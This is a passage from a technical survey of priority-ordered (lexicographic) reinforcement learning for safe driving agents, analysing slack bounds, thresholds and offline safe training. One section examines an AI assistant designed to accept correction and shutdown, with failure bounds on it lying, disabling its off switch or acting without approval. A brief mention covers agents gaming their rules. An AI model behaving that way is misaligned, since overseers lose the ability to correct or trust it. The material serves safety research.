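Shakerinava and colleagues prove that under strict priority, as in ordinary MDPs, there is a policy that depends only on the current state, never randomises, and is optimal from every starting state. The result holds for every finite lexicographic MDP with discount factors below one. A planner can find such a policy by computing the optimal values for the first reward, keeping only the actions that achieve them, and then optimising the second reward over those actions. The remaining actions tie exactly on the first reward,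 so the agent can choose any of them at every step without losing any of that reward. The theorem does not directly cover the safety model above, because the probability of safety is undiscounted.

Constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises one reward while keeping others within fixed limits, lack this property. Their optimal policies may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts.

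Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. A tolerance band permits a limited trade, but the agent then keeps some actions that fall short of the best available on the first reward.

### A band around every action

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) adds slack to the lexicographic MDP because, under strict priority, a planner would refuse even a large saving in cost if it added a minimal risk. Its example is a car that can drive itself on main roads but needs its driver elsewhere. The car ranks journey time above driver fatigue when the driver is alert, and reverses the order when the driver is tired. The planner may give up ten seconds of expected journey time to use more roads where the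 car can drive itself.

The method applies relative slack to actions. In each state *s*, the first set A₁(s) contains every action. After working out the values for reward *i*, the planner keeps

Aᵢ₊₁(s) = { a in Aᵢ(s) : max Qᵢ(s, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ≤ ηᵢ },

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ in Aᵢ(s) and ηᵢ is the slack for a single action. An action survives if taking it once costs at most ηᵢ compared with the best action still available.

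The planner computes these sets with lexicographic value iteration. Ordinary value iteration starts with a guess for the value of every state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest Q-value it can calculate from the current guesses, until the values stop changing. The lexicographic version does this for the first reward using all actions, holds the resulting values fixed, and drops the actions that fall outside the slack. It then does the same for the second reward using the remaining actions, and so on down the list.

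If the order of rewards differs between parts of the state space, the planner solves one part at a time and holds the values elsewhere fixed. Wray and his co-authors prove that this converges if the part with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. When the order changes between states, the lexicographic policy can be impossible to reproduce with any single weighted sum of the rewards, even with no slack. In their four-state example, the agent stays put in every state under the lexicographic policy. A weighted sum gives the same result only if the first reward has a weight of exactly 1/3 in two of the states and exactly 2/3 in the other two.

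Tests of the method used road maps of ten cities. On streets north of Boston Common, the policy took a direct route when the driver was alert and a longer route, on which the car could drive itself, when the driver was tired. On the New York map, which had 3,608 states, lexicographic value iteration took about 12% longer than value iteration with a weighted sum. The tests measured computing time, not how much of the ten-second allowance the policies used.

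### How small losses accumulate

Each Q-value is correct only if the agent acts optimally after the action in question, but a policy with slack can use the slack again in the next state.

Let V(s) be the best achievable value for the top reward, and let π be a policy that always takes an action within η of the best. Its first action costs at most η compared with V(s), provided the agent gives nothing up later. In the next state it can give up another η, which the discount reduces to γη as measured from the start. The state after that adds γ²η, and the total loss is at most

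η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ).

To keep the total within a band δ, the planner must therefore set

η = (1 − γ)δ.

This is the setting that Wray and colleagues use, and their proof unrolls the values in the same way.

An agent can reach the limit. Suppose that at every step a car can either keep its full distance from other traffic or cut in slightly closer, which is more comfortable but lowers the safety reward by 0.1. The Q-values assume that the car cuts in only once, so the two actions always differ by 0.1. With η at 0.1, cutting in passes the test at every step, and the car does it for the whole drive. At γ = 0.99, the discounted loss adds up to 10. The scores are accurate, so the loss doesn't come from measurement error. It doesn't come from a cycle between options either, because the planner compares every action with the safest one available.

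| Discount factor γ | Slack per step for a total band of 1 | Largest total loss with a slack of 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 100 |

The right value of γ depends on how often the planner decides. With ten decisions a second and γ at 0.99, a reward ten seconds ahead counts for about 37% of its full value. A planner that decides twenty times a second needs γ at about 0.995 to give that reward the same weight, and its slack per step must be half as large to keep the same total band. Ten minutes at ten decisions a second contains 6,000 decisions, so without a discount, a total band of 1 over that period allows about 0.00017 per decision. If the drive has no length limit and there is no discount, any fixed positive slack per step lets the total grow without limit.

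### Why the safe setting can be too strict

The rule η = (1 − γ)δ keeps the total loss within δ even if an agent uses its full slack at every step, but many agents would use it only a few times. With γ at 0.99, a total allowance of ten seconds becomes 0.1 seconds at each junction. This limit would rule out a single three-second detour that lets a tired driver rest for the remainder of the trip, although the detour uses less than a third of the total. A slack of three seconds per junction would allow the detour, but it would also allow a policy that loses up to 300 seconds.

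The designer wants to give up at most ten seconds in total, wherever they do the most good, and no slack per step can express that preference. Wray and colleagues say of their strong bound that designers can relax it in practice. The agent then has more choice, but the proof no longer guarantees that the loss stays within δ.

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, make the same objection, that slack on each action restricts the agent too much. They cite a 2015 result by Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. For example, with a total band of 1 and a slack of 0.01 per step, the planner rejects any action that lowers the top reward by 0.02. If the agent would need that action only once, and it would gain 1,000 on the second reward, the planner gives up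 the 1,000 even though the action would keep the agent well within the total band. The shortfall has no upper limit, because the 1,000 could be replaced with any larger number.

### One budget for the whole run

Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein solved this by converting the problem into a series of constrained MDPs. The planner first optimises the top reward alone and records the best value from the starting state. It then optimises the second reward under the constraint that the top reward stays within δ₁ of that value. For the third reward it keeps the first constraint and adds another for the second reward, and so on down the list. The agent can use its slack in many small amounts or all at once.

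Miura and colleagues applied this approach to journeys that end at a goal, with undiscounted costs, and compared it with lexicographic value iteration on three kinds of task. They gave both methods the same number as slack, but value iteration applied it to each action, so its limit was looser. In a search-and-rescue task, value iteration's policies changed abruptly as the slack grew, while the budgeted policies traded rescue time against fuel more gradually. On one of three simulated racetracks, value iteration failed to give up any time for smoother driving and safer positions. On the other two, the methods reached similar values, but value iteration's fluctuated more. The results show that slack per action often works tolerably in practice, even at a setting without the guarantee.

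The series of constrained problems takes more computation. The direct method writes each one as a linear program over all states. On a racetrack with 74,636 states and the smallest slack, this method took 361.8 seconds. Miura and her co-authors used heuristic search, which generates only the states that look useful, and one version solved the same problem in 22.6 seconds after generating 3,766 states. On the larger rescue maps, the linear program solved none of the 30 instances within the one-hour time limit and the memory limit. The search methods solved 17 to 28 of them, depending on the settings.

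A budget for the whole run also makes randomising worthwhile. In one of their examples, an agent has two paths to its goal. The first has a cost of 0 on the top objective and 1 on the second, and the other has the reverse. The slack on the top objective is 0.3. An agent that always takes the same path must take the first, at a cost of 1 on the second objective. An agent that takes the other path 30% of the time has an average cost of 0.3 on the top objective, which is the most the band allows, and lowers its average cost on the second to 0.7. Strict priority never requires such randomising. With a slack budget, forbidding it also makes planning computationally hard, because finding the best policy that does not randomise is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general.

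This example is worrying if the top objective measures safety violations. The violation is 0 in 70% of drives and 1 in the rest, which is more than three times the band. The budget limits the average over many drives, so any one drive can still have a large loss. Designers who care about single drives would need a measure that counts the worst cases separately, such as the conditional value at risk in Wongpiromsarn's method.

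A planner that recalculates its policy during the drive can also exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 0.3 and a route has ten junctions, each with a more comfortable option that lowers the safety score by 0.3. A planner that fixes its policy at the start can take only one of these options. If it replans at every junction, measuring its loss against the best drive still possible from there, it gets a new allowance of 0.3 each time. It can then take all ten options and lose 3 in total. To prevent this, the planner must track the slack it has used and subtract it from the budget.

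Discounting also lets a large loss fit within a budget if it comes late enough. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 100 at step 460 lowers the value at the start by only about 0.98, which is within a budget of 1. A per-step slack of 0.01 would have prevented this loss, because it applies in every state the agent reaches, however late. Miura and colleagues avoid the problem by counting every cost in full until the agent reaches its goal, which works only for tasks that end.

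### Learning the values while applying the slack

The methods so far assume that the planner knows how its actions affect the world. Skalse and colleagues let the agent learn by trial and error. Their value-based algorithm estimates Q-values separately for each reward. In most steps, it filters the actions by each estimate in order and picks at random among those that remain. In the other steps, it picks at random from all actions, and it does this less often as training proceeds.

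After each step, the agent updates Qᵢ, its estimate for the action it took, towards the reward it received plus γ times the highest Qᵢ in the next state. It takes that highest value only from actions that survive the filters for more important rewards. Otherwise, the estimate for comfort would include the value of comfortable actions that the safety filter will remove.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to a policy that is optimal under strict priority if five conditions hold:

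- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- The discount factors are below one, or every policy eventually ends the task.
- The learning rates shrink slowly enough to keep correcting errors, but fast enough for the noise to average out. This also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.
- The tolerance τ is greater than zero but smaller than the smallest difference between the true values of two actions, across all states and rewards.

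The last condition explains why the method needs such small tolerances. Some tolerance is necessary because the agent's choice between equally good actions would otherwise depend on noise in the learned estimates. But if the tolerance is above the smallest true difference, the agent could treat a worse action as equal to the best one. The slack can therefore be used to cover estimation error, but not to trade some safety for comfort.

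Taken literally, the condition even rules out exact ties, because two equally valued actions differ by zero and τ cannot be smaller than that. The first reward would then settle every choice, so the minimum is presumably meant to cover only actions whose values differ. Skalse and colleagues admit that the condition is strong and that designers generally cannot know the upper limit on τ in advance.

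For larger tolerances they prove the weaker guarantee of a total loss of up to τ/(1 − γ), the same sum that Wray and colleagues derived. It covers the first two rewards but not the third or any below it. A two-action example shows why:

| Action | Safety | Lawfulness | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0 |

Higher numbers are better here. Under strict priority, the agent takes A because it is safer. With a slack of 0.05, both actions pass the safety filter, and the agent takes B because it scores higher on lawfulness by more than the slack. Comfort falls from 1 to 0, and the outcome would be the same if the comfort values were a thousand times further apart. Miura and colleagues describe the same effect in the racetrack results, where more slack on the first cost allowed a better result on the second, which tightened the limit for the third.

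A later model gives designers more control over which objectives benefit from slack. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) arranges objectives in a graph and puts a separate slack on each link between a more important objective and a less important one. A designer could then allow a small loss of safety to improve lawfulness, but none to improve comfort. A chain of links gives the lexicographic MDP, and a fan gives the constrained MDP.

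Skalse and colleagues also have an algorithm that trains the policy directly. It first raises the top objective, then the second, while requiring the top one to stay within τ of the level it reached. A multiplier enforces this by giving the top objective more weight whenever it falls too low, so in effect the agent follows a weighted sum whose weights adjust during training. In the basic version, the tolerance applies to the expected reward over the whole run, so it does not build up step by step. But the algorithm shrinks τ towards zero during training, so it too ends with strict priority. Neither algorithm guarantees safe behaviour while the agent is still learning.

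### Errors in learning, planning and a long horizon

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, includes learning and planning errors in the guarantee itself. The agent is an AI assistant that should accept correction and shutdown by the people who oversee it. It has five utilities, in this order:

1. waiting for human approval before acting;
2. keeping the off switch working;
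3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing its task, with a utility between −B and B.

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the assistant maximises a weighted sum. The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease down the list and must satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅,

α₄ > (2B/c)α₅,

where *c* is a number between 0 and 1. A sum can enforce priorities here because approval and truthfulness have fixed scores such as +1 and −1, which leave a minimum gap. Irreversible effects have a continuous penalty, so *c* acts as the smallest penalty that is certain to outweigh any gain on the task. The assistant may accept smaller side effects in return for a better result, much as it would with a tolerance band.

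With B = 1 and *c* = 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. Nayebi proves that, in a single round with no errors, an assistant with such weights waits for approval, tells the truth, leaves the switch alone and causes no irreversible effects.

Errors weaken this in proportion to their size. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned total utility, and ε_ctrl the amount by which the planner falls short of the best plan. The probability that the assistant acts without approval, shuts itself down, lies or has an irreversible effect is then at most

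(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃),

where the margins Δ₁ to Δ₃ measure how comfortably the weights meet the conditions. The weights above give margins of 1, 21 and 0.1. With a perfect planner and a model error of 0.01, on a total that spans about 158 points, the limit on the probability of failure is already 44%. Wider gaps between the weights would reduce it, although heavier weights also magnify any error in the utilities they multiply.

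For *T* rounds, the limit becomes

(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × C × (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾),

where *C* is again a sum of inverse margins, after each margin has lost an amount ε₀ to cover the influence of later rounds. Model error grows by 1/(1 − γ), as slack per step does. The last factor grows exponentially with the number of rounds, because planning error limits only the total discounted loss. A failure in round *t* reduces the total by its margin times γᵗ, so a planner can fail in a late round and still count as nearly optimal.

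The theorem also requires every margin to exceed ε₀ = 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. This rules out nearly all practical discount factors. The third margin is smaller than α₄, and S is more than 4.5α₄ because the conditions on the weights make α₁ larger than 1.5α₄ and α₂ and α₃ each larger than α₄. The third margin can therefore exceed ε₀ only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/9, which means γ is below 0.1. An assistant with such a discount factor gives a reward two rounds ahead less than 1% of its full weight.

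Even with γ close to 0.1, the last factor is about 1.1 billion for ten rounds, and a smaller γ makes it larger. The limit would fall below 100% only if the combined error were less than a billionth of the smallest remaining margin. The ceiling of 0.1 on γ follows from the order of the weights and the conditions on them, whatever their size. Nayebi suggests that future methods could widen the gaps between weights as γ approaches one, but wider gaps cannot raise that ceiling.

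The errors that matter for the theorem are also harder to control than those developers usually measure. Nayebi's abstract refers to utilities learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error over every possible history. As with a planner's safety score, a small average error is not enough, because an assistant that maximises the total has a reason to seek out the rare situations where the error raises it.

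## Training a policy in priority order: threshold Q-learning and LexiSafe

Small losses allowed at every step can add up to a large loss over a long run. A designer could instead set a threshold τ for the whole run, so that the agent turns to the next objective once it expects to earn at least τ on the top one. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári built a learning algorithm on this idea in 1998. Tercan and Prabhu show that the algorithm fails on some very simple tasks, because the agent applies the whole-run threshold to each action separately.

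### One value function per objective

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning keeps a separate Q-function for each objective. To choose an action in state *s*, the agent:

1. replaces each Q₁(s, a) with min(Q₁(s, a), τ₁);
2. keeps the actions that share the highest result, which is τ₁ if any action reaches it;
3. repeats both steps with Q₂ and τ₂ among the remaining actions, and so on down the list;
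4. picks the action with the highest value on the last objective, which has no threshold.

Ordinary Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Gábor and his co-authors kept the form of the equation but cut the value off at every step:

Q̂ᵢ(s, a) = min( τᵢ, expected value of [ r + γ max Q̂ᵢ(s′, a′) ] ),

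where the maximum runs over the actions in the next state that survive the filters for more important objectives.

A toll budget illustrates the problem. Tercan and Prabhu describe a driver whose employer refunds tolls up to a limit, so the driver has no reason to save money below it and wants the most enjoyable trip within it. Suppose the limit is $30 and the first leg costs $20. From the next city, the driver can take a plain road for $10 or a scenic one for $30. Tolls count as negative rewards, so the threshold τ₁ is −30, and future rewards are not discounted. The first leg and the plain road together cost $30, which just meets the threshold. But at the second city, the algorithm lowers the plain road's value from −10 to −30, because it caps values at the threshold. The first leg then gets a value of −20 − 30 = −50, as if the driver could not stay within the limit.

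The agent avoids this error if it learns ordinary Q-values and applies the threshold only when comparing actions. The first leg then correctly gets −30, but the driver still overspends. At the second city the scenic road has a value of −30, which meets the threshold, so the driver takes it and pays $50 in all. Q-values count only future rewards, so they leave out the $20 already spent. Vamplew and colleagues reported this failure in 2011, for tasks where rewards for the top objective arrive along the way. No equation based only on the current city can fix it, because the right choice there depends on what the driver has already paid.

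### A maze where both settings fail

Tercan and Prabhu describe another failure, which occurs even when the top objective gives a reward only at the end. In their maze, the goal is two squares above the start, with a penalty tile in between. The agent can cross the tile and arrive in two steps, or go round it in four. The top objective gives a reward R, here 1, for reaching the goal, and the second gives a penalty of 5 for stepping on the tile. The agent should take the detour, since both routes reach the goal.

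Suppose γ is 0.9 and the threshold is 1. The step into the goal is worth 1. At the start, going up towards the penalty tile is worth 0.9 and going right towards the detour is worth 0.729. Neither reaches the threshold, so the agent keeps only the higher-valued action and crosses the tile. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 does not help, because the algorithm then caps the value of the last step at 0.7 and values the step before it at 0.63. Only the last step can reach the threshold, so the agent ignores the second objective until that step.

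Without discounting, every action is worth 1 as long as the agent can still reach the goal afterwards, so all actions pass and the second objective decides which one the agent takes. An agent that keeps pushing against the outer wall stays where it is and never touches the penalty tile, so it scores perfectly on the second objective. Each push passes because its Q-value is calculated as if the agent will head for the goal immediately afterwards.

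A fixed slack around the best action, which Tercan and Prabhu call absolute slacking, fails in much the same way. To allow the detour at the start, the slack must be at least γ(1 − γ²)R. To make the agent take the last step into the goal rather than push against the wall, the slack must be below (1 − γ)R. A slack can meet both conditions only if γ is below about 0.62. At γ = 0.99, the detour needs a slack of almost 0.02R, and one push against the wall costs only 0.01R. The bound from the previous section gives no protection here, since a slack of 0.02R per step allows a total loss of nearly twice the goal reward R.

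Vamplew and colleagues did not run into this problem in their own undiscounted tests. Tercan and Prabhu think this is because the second objective in those tests was to save time, which pushed the agent to finish.

They also tried basing each value on the action the agent would actually take next, but the values began to oscillate. Once the value of pushing against the wall passes the threshold, the agent may keep pushing forever, so that value falls below the threshold. The agent then heads for the goal again, the value of a single push recovers, and the cycle repeats.

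A longer maze has four rows of penalty tiles. The penalty is 5 per tile in the first and last rows and 4 in the two middle rows, and avoiding any row takes two extra steps. An agent with time for two detours should avoid the first and last rows. A fixed threshold cannot produce this policy, because values rise towards the goal, so a threshold low enough to allow the first detour also allows all the later ones. Slack of a fixed size fails too, because a delay near the goal reduces value more after discounting, so slack wide enough for the last detour also allows all the earlier ones. In both cases the agent evaluates each detour separately and does not track how much time it has used.

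### Slack in simulated city driving

Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to neural networks and trained a simulated car to cross a busy four-way intersection. They found that the cut-off makes the algorithm very sensitive to errors in the network. Suppose that a collision gives a reward of −1 and the threshold is −0.2. In a safe state, the update returns the correct value of −0.2 only if the network underestimates the next value by no more than

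τ(1 − 1/γ),

which is about 0.002 at γ = 0.99. A larger underestimate pushes a safe action below the threshold.

They also warn that a policy trained this way can be "arbitrarily bad", even if another policy would meet the threshold in every state. In their view, the original algorithm suits only tasks that tolerate small local imperfections. Driving fits this condition poorly, because a single bad decision at an intersection can cause a crash.

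Their own version learns ordinary Q-values and replaces the fixed threshold with slack around the best action. This restores the guarantee that the total loss is at most slack/(1 − γ), but the guarantee is weak at the values they used. During training they set the slack on safety to 0.2, which at γ = 0.99 allows a total loss of 20, when the penalty for a collision is 1. Even at γ = 0.8, the allowed loss equals the penalty for one immediate collision.

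The car had four objectives, in this order: make only possible lane changes, avoid collisions, follow the rules on right of way and turning lanes, and drive comfortably at a good speed. Hand-written rules handled the first and last, and networks learned the other two. The safety reward was −1 for a collision, and also for coming within three seconds of one while the gap in time was still shrinking. Li and Czarnecki compared three agents over 1,000 random episodes, after up to 30 hours of training:

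| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Wrong turning lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of rewards | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Priority order with slack | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Priority order with slack, and a separate safety estimate for each nearby vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Replacing the weighted sum with a priority order cut collisions by a factor of three. Keeping that order but changing the safety network cut them by another factor of three. The new network estimated the danger from each of up to 32 vehicles separately and used the worst estimate. A better measure of danger therefore helped about as much as the priority order did. The agent with both changes still crashed in about one episode in 28. Both priority-order agents used slack, so the experiment cannot separate crashes the slack allowed from those caused by faulty estimates. The weighted-sum agent may also have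 had poor weights, although Li and Czarnecki tried several sets and found none that worked much better.

At one point in training, videos showed that the weighted-sum agent had learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait for all the traffic to clear, even though it appeared to be improving. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) discusses a related problem called "norm avoidance", in which an agent learns to game the rules it is supposed to follow.

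### Protecting higher objectives with cones

Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly instead of choosing actions by Q-value. The policy is a neural network with parameters θ, and Fᵢ(θ) is its expected total reward on objective *i* from the start of a run. Each threshold then applies to this total, so there is no need to find one threshold that suits every state.

The gradient ∇Fᵢ is the direction in which a small change in the parameters raises Fᵢ fastest. At each step, the algorithm takes the gradient of the first objective that is still below its threshold, or of the last objective if all the others are satisfied. Following that gradient could lower a more important objective, so the algorithm first changes the gradient's direction.

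An earlier method removed only the part of the step that pointed against the higher objective's gradient, which can leave a step at right angles to it. Such a step does no harm if it is infinitely small. A real step on a curved surface can lose height, as when someone walks sideways off the top of a ridge. In one of the illustrations, F₁ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 this way. Tercan and Prabhu therefore require every step *u* to point at least slightly uphill on each higher objective:

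(∇F₁ · u) / (|∇F₁| |u|) ≥ sin Δ.

The directions that satisfy this condition form a cone around ∇F₁, and a larger angle Δ makes the cone narrower. If the lower objective's gradient lies outside the cone, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector in the cone. If there are several higher objectives, the algorithm repeats this for each one in turn, and it stops if the result does not lie in all the cones.

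They prove that this never lowers a higher-priority objective, provided that every Fᵢ is concave (shaped like a single dome), its slope changes at a rate of at most L, and the steps are small enough. If two objectives have perpendicular gradients of equal length and Δ is 2°, the step size can be at most about 0.07/L. Near the peak of F₁, its gradient and the largest safe step both shrink towards zero.

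A test on two simple functions, F₁ and F₂, also shows that protecting F₁ can hold back F₂. The algorithm finished with F₁ at −0.450, above its threshold of −0.5, and F₂ at −0.580. A second version protects F₁ only when it is close to its threshold. F₁ then ended at −0.496 and F₂ improved to −0.554, but the path zigzagged because the algorithm repeatedly let F₁ fall too far and had to correct. Both versions fell short of the best F₂ achievable within the threshold, which is about −0.44 by direct calculation.

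The proof does not carry over to a neural network that learns by trial and error, because expected reward is generally not concave in the network's parameters and the algorithm estimates each gradient from a single episode. The algorithm also uses that episode to check whether an objective has reached its threshold, so if a policy reaches the goal nine times out of ten, about nine out of ten updates train it on the lower-priority objective.

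Tercan and Prabhu tested the algorithm on two maze tasks, each with ten random starting points for training. In the first task, avoiding penalty tiles took priority over saving time. Vamplew's group had seen threshold Q-learning fail on this kind of task. Seven of the ten runs found policies that succeeded in 90% of 100 test episodes. In the second task, reaching the goal took priority over avoiding penalty tiles, and only four of the ten runs reached 90%. In one successful run, the agent reached the goal slightly less often for a while as it learned to avoid the tiles, so the projection did not fully protect the top objective during training.

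In a third task, the agent had to find a particular fruit among 32, each with six nutrients to consider. Threshold Q-learning and projection without a cone both failed. Cone projection worked with the right Δ, but the result was sensitive to that setting and was an average of only three runs. Cone projection can therefore solve some small problems that threshold Q-learning can't, but these tests give little reason to rely on it for a car, since more than half the runs on the second maze fell short of 90%.

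### Learning from recorded data

All of these agents learn by making mistakes, which is acceptable in a maze but dangerous on a road. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a policy entirely from a record of past behaviour. Each entry holds a state, the action taken, the next state, a reward and a cost, which is a violation score for that step. The policy's average total cost must stay below a limit κ, which is an absolute threshold.

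The first phase reduces cost. Two networks estimate the future cost of the recorded actions and the typical future cost in each state. The difference between them is the cost advantage Aᶜ, which is negative for an action that is safer than usual. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, and each one counts with weight

exp(−β Aᶜ).

With β = 1, an action with a cost advantage of −1 has a weight of about 2.7, and one with an advantage of +1 has a weight of about 0.37. The policy therefore copies the safer actions more closely.

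The second phase continues to train the same network to earn reward. The weights become

exp(β Aʳ − λ Aᶜ),

where Aʳ is the reward advantage and λ sets the penalty on costly actions. If the estimated cost is above κ, λ rises, and if it is below κ, λ falls until it reaches zero. The reward phase thus follows a weighted sum whose weight adjusts during training, much as in the policy-based algorithm of Skalse and colleagues.

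The reward phase is tied to the safety phase by starting from its network weights and by λ, which penalises cost. The formal definition also limits how far the policy's action probabilities may move, but it measures that distance from the policy that produced the data. If the recorded drivers often followed too closely, this limit would not stop the policy from returning to that behaviour, because doing so would bring it nearer to the data. λ would not stop it either while the estimated cost stays below κ. In the single-cost algorithm, the two phases alternate at every training step, so each reward update at least follows a new cost update.

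Another weakness of the estimate that controls λ is that it does not cover the states that the new policy reaches. Both versions of the algorithm compute it from a random batch of the recorded data. In the version with several costs, it is partly the average predicted cost over the recorded states in that batch. The policy learns only from recorded actions, but it can combine them in new ways and reach situations that the data hardly contain. For example, it might combine one driver's late braking with another's fast approach. The recorded states stay the same, so the estimate may barely change and λ can stay low while the real cost rises.

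Yang and colleagues build some caution into the cost networks. In training, they weight underestimates of a state's typical cost by 0.7 and overestimates by 0.3, so the estimates lean towards higher costs. This helps where there is training data but offers no assurance elsewhere.

### What the guarantees cover

The main safety theorem concerns the policy from the first phase. With probability at least 1 − ϱ, its average total cost is at most

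κ + constant × c √C × √(dL log d + log(1/ϱ)) / ((1 − γ)² √N),

where *c* is the largest possible cost of one step, *N* the number of recorded steps, *d* the number of parameters in the network and *L* its number of layers. The excess over κ shrinks as the record grows, but slowly. At γ = 0.995, the value used in the experiments, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 40,000. If the constant, *c* and C are all 1, a small network with 20,000 parameters in three layers would need about 10¹⁵ recorded steps to bring the excess down to 1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be loose for deep networks.

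C measures how well the data cover the new policy's behaviour. No combination of state and action may be more than C times as common under the new policy as in the data. If close overtaking makes up 0.1% of the recorded steps and 10% of the new policy's steps, C must be at least 100, which makes the excess ten times larger than with perfect coverage. If the new policy does something that never occurs in the data, no finite C is large enough and the theorem does not apply, although the cost estimate is least reliable in such new situations.

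One step of the proof also goes further than the coverage condition allows. It turns a small average error on the recorded data into a limit on the error for every state and action, but the condition supports only a limit on the average error over what the policy does. As with Nayebi's assistant, this matters because an optimiser can seek out the rare cases where the error is large.

A second theorem limits how much reward the final policy loses, but no theorem limits its safety cost. Yang and colleagues combine the two results into the number of samples needed for a "safe optimal policy", although the cost limit applies to the policy from the first phase and the reward limit to the policy from the second. The second phase therefore has no safety guarantee, even though training for reward can favour less safe behaviour. Yang and colleagues assume that this training preserves what the network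 learned about safety, and expect this to hold in practice.

### Results in simulators

The evidence for the final policy comes from running it in simulators. Yang and colleagues used five tasks where a simulated robot must move without exceeding a speed limit, and seven where a ball, car, drone or four-legged robot runs or circles within limits. They trained five policies per task and tested them on 250 runs in total. A normalised cost below 1 means that the average cost was under the limit. These are the averages over all twelve tasks, calculated from the individual results:

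| Method | Approach | Tasks under the limit | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | Imitates only safe recordings | 9 of 12 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| COptiDICE | Reweights the recorded data | 4 of 12 | 0.52 | 2.45 |
| CPQ | Penalises unfamiliar actions | 7 of 12 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| FISOR | Enforces hard constraints | 12 of 12 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| LSPC-O | Uses separate safety and reward models | 12 of 12 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
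| LexiSafe | Trains one model in priority order | 12 of 12 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

LexiSafe has the highest average reward and meets the cost limit on every task, but it uses nearly three times as much of the allowed cost as LSPC-O. On some tasks, reward also rises substantially. In the task where a ball must run in circles, reward rises from 0.47 to 0.71 as cost rises from 0.01 to 0.61. On other tasks, reward barely changes. The simulated cheetah's reward is 0.97 under both methods, but its cost is 0.10 with LSPC-O and 0.69 with LexiSafe. The running car's reward rises from 0.97 to 0.98 while its cost rises from 0.13 to 0.85. Because the threshold does not penalise cost below κ, the reward phase can let cost rise towards κ even for little extra reward.

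In a separate driving experiment, Yang and colleagues tested the version with several costs. They trained one policy to reduce crashes first and speeding second, and another with the order reversed. Both times, training brought the first cost under its limit, then the second, and then raised the reward while both costs stayed low. Training on a weighted sum of the same costs and reward did not achieve comparable safety, even when a crash counted 5,000 times as much as speeding.

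The experiment shows that training can follow either order, but not what happens when the two limits conflict, because the policy could meet both. Tercan and Prabhu note that the order of the constraints does not affect the best policy when one policy can satisfy them all. A harder test would make the car choose between speeding and crashing, and check which limit it breaks.

### Average cost and the cost of one run

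All the limits in this section apply to averages. Q-values are expected totals, cone projection protects expected rewards, and LexiSafe's theorem and benchmark both concern average cost. LexiSafe's policy for the simulated swimmer has an average normalised cost of 0.92. It could have that cost on every run, or no cost on half its runs and 1.84, far over the limit, on the rest.

Yang and colleagues treat any average normalised cost below 1 as equally safe, but a lower average puts a tighter cap on the share of runs that can reach the limit. Because costs cannot be negative, that share is at most the average itself. An average of 0.92 allows up to 92% of the tested runs to reach the limit. On the same task, LSPC-O's average of 0.14 allows at most 14%, and FISOR's 0.00 allows at most 0.5%, allowing for rounding. A designer who cares about each drive should therefore prefer a lower average even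 when every method is under the limit.

Limiting individual runs directly requires the agent to know what it has already spent. Tercan and Prabhu suggest adding the remaining budget to the state, so when the driver who has paid $20 in tolls arrives at the second city, the state includes the $10 left. At the end of the trip, the reward is the driver's enjoyment if the trip stayed within budget. Otherwise it is −λ times the overspend (a different λ from LexiSafe's). They prove that this reward ranks any two complete trips in the same order as the original budget and preferences do.

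The proof compares trips with known outcomes. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent that maximises average reward may still gamble. Suppose one destination gives an enjoyment of 5 within the budget every time. Another gives 20 within the budget on 99% of trips and goes $2 over on the rest. With λ = 100, the second has an average reward of 17.8, so the driver takes it and sometimes overspends. The driver chooses the first only if λ is above 740, and a smaller chance of overspending would require an even larger λ.

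If the driver knows every toll in advance, they can keep each trip within the budget by never taking a road that would leave too little money for the cheapest way to finish. An estimate of the average toll is not enough, because a road that usually costs $5 might cost $50 on the day.

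## Choosing among candidate trajectories: RECTOR

LexiSafe and the other training methods build the tolerance into the policy, so changing it requires retraining. A planner can also apply a tolerance band after training, when it picks one of several trajectories proposed by a model. Motion-prediction models usually choose by confidence, the probability the model assigns to each proposal. RECTOR, a research system published in May 2026 by the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, instead ranks the proposals by rules, without changing the model.

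### From six candidates to one

RECTOR checks the model's six five-second trajectories against 28 rules in four tiers:

| Tier | Rules | Examples | Average number of candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
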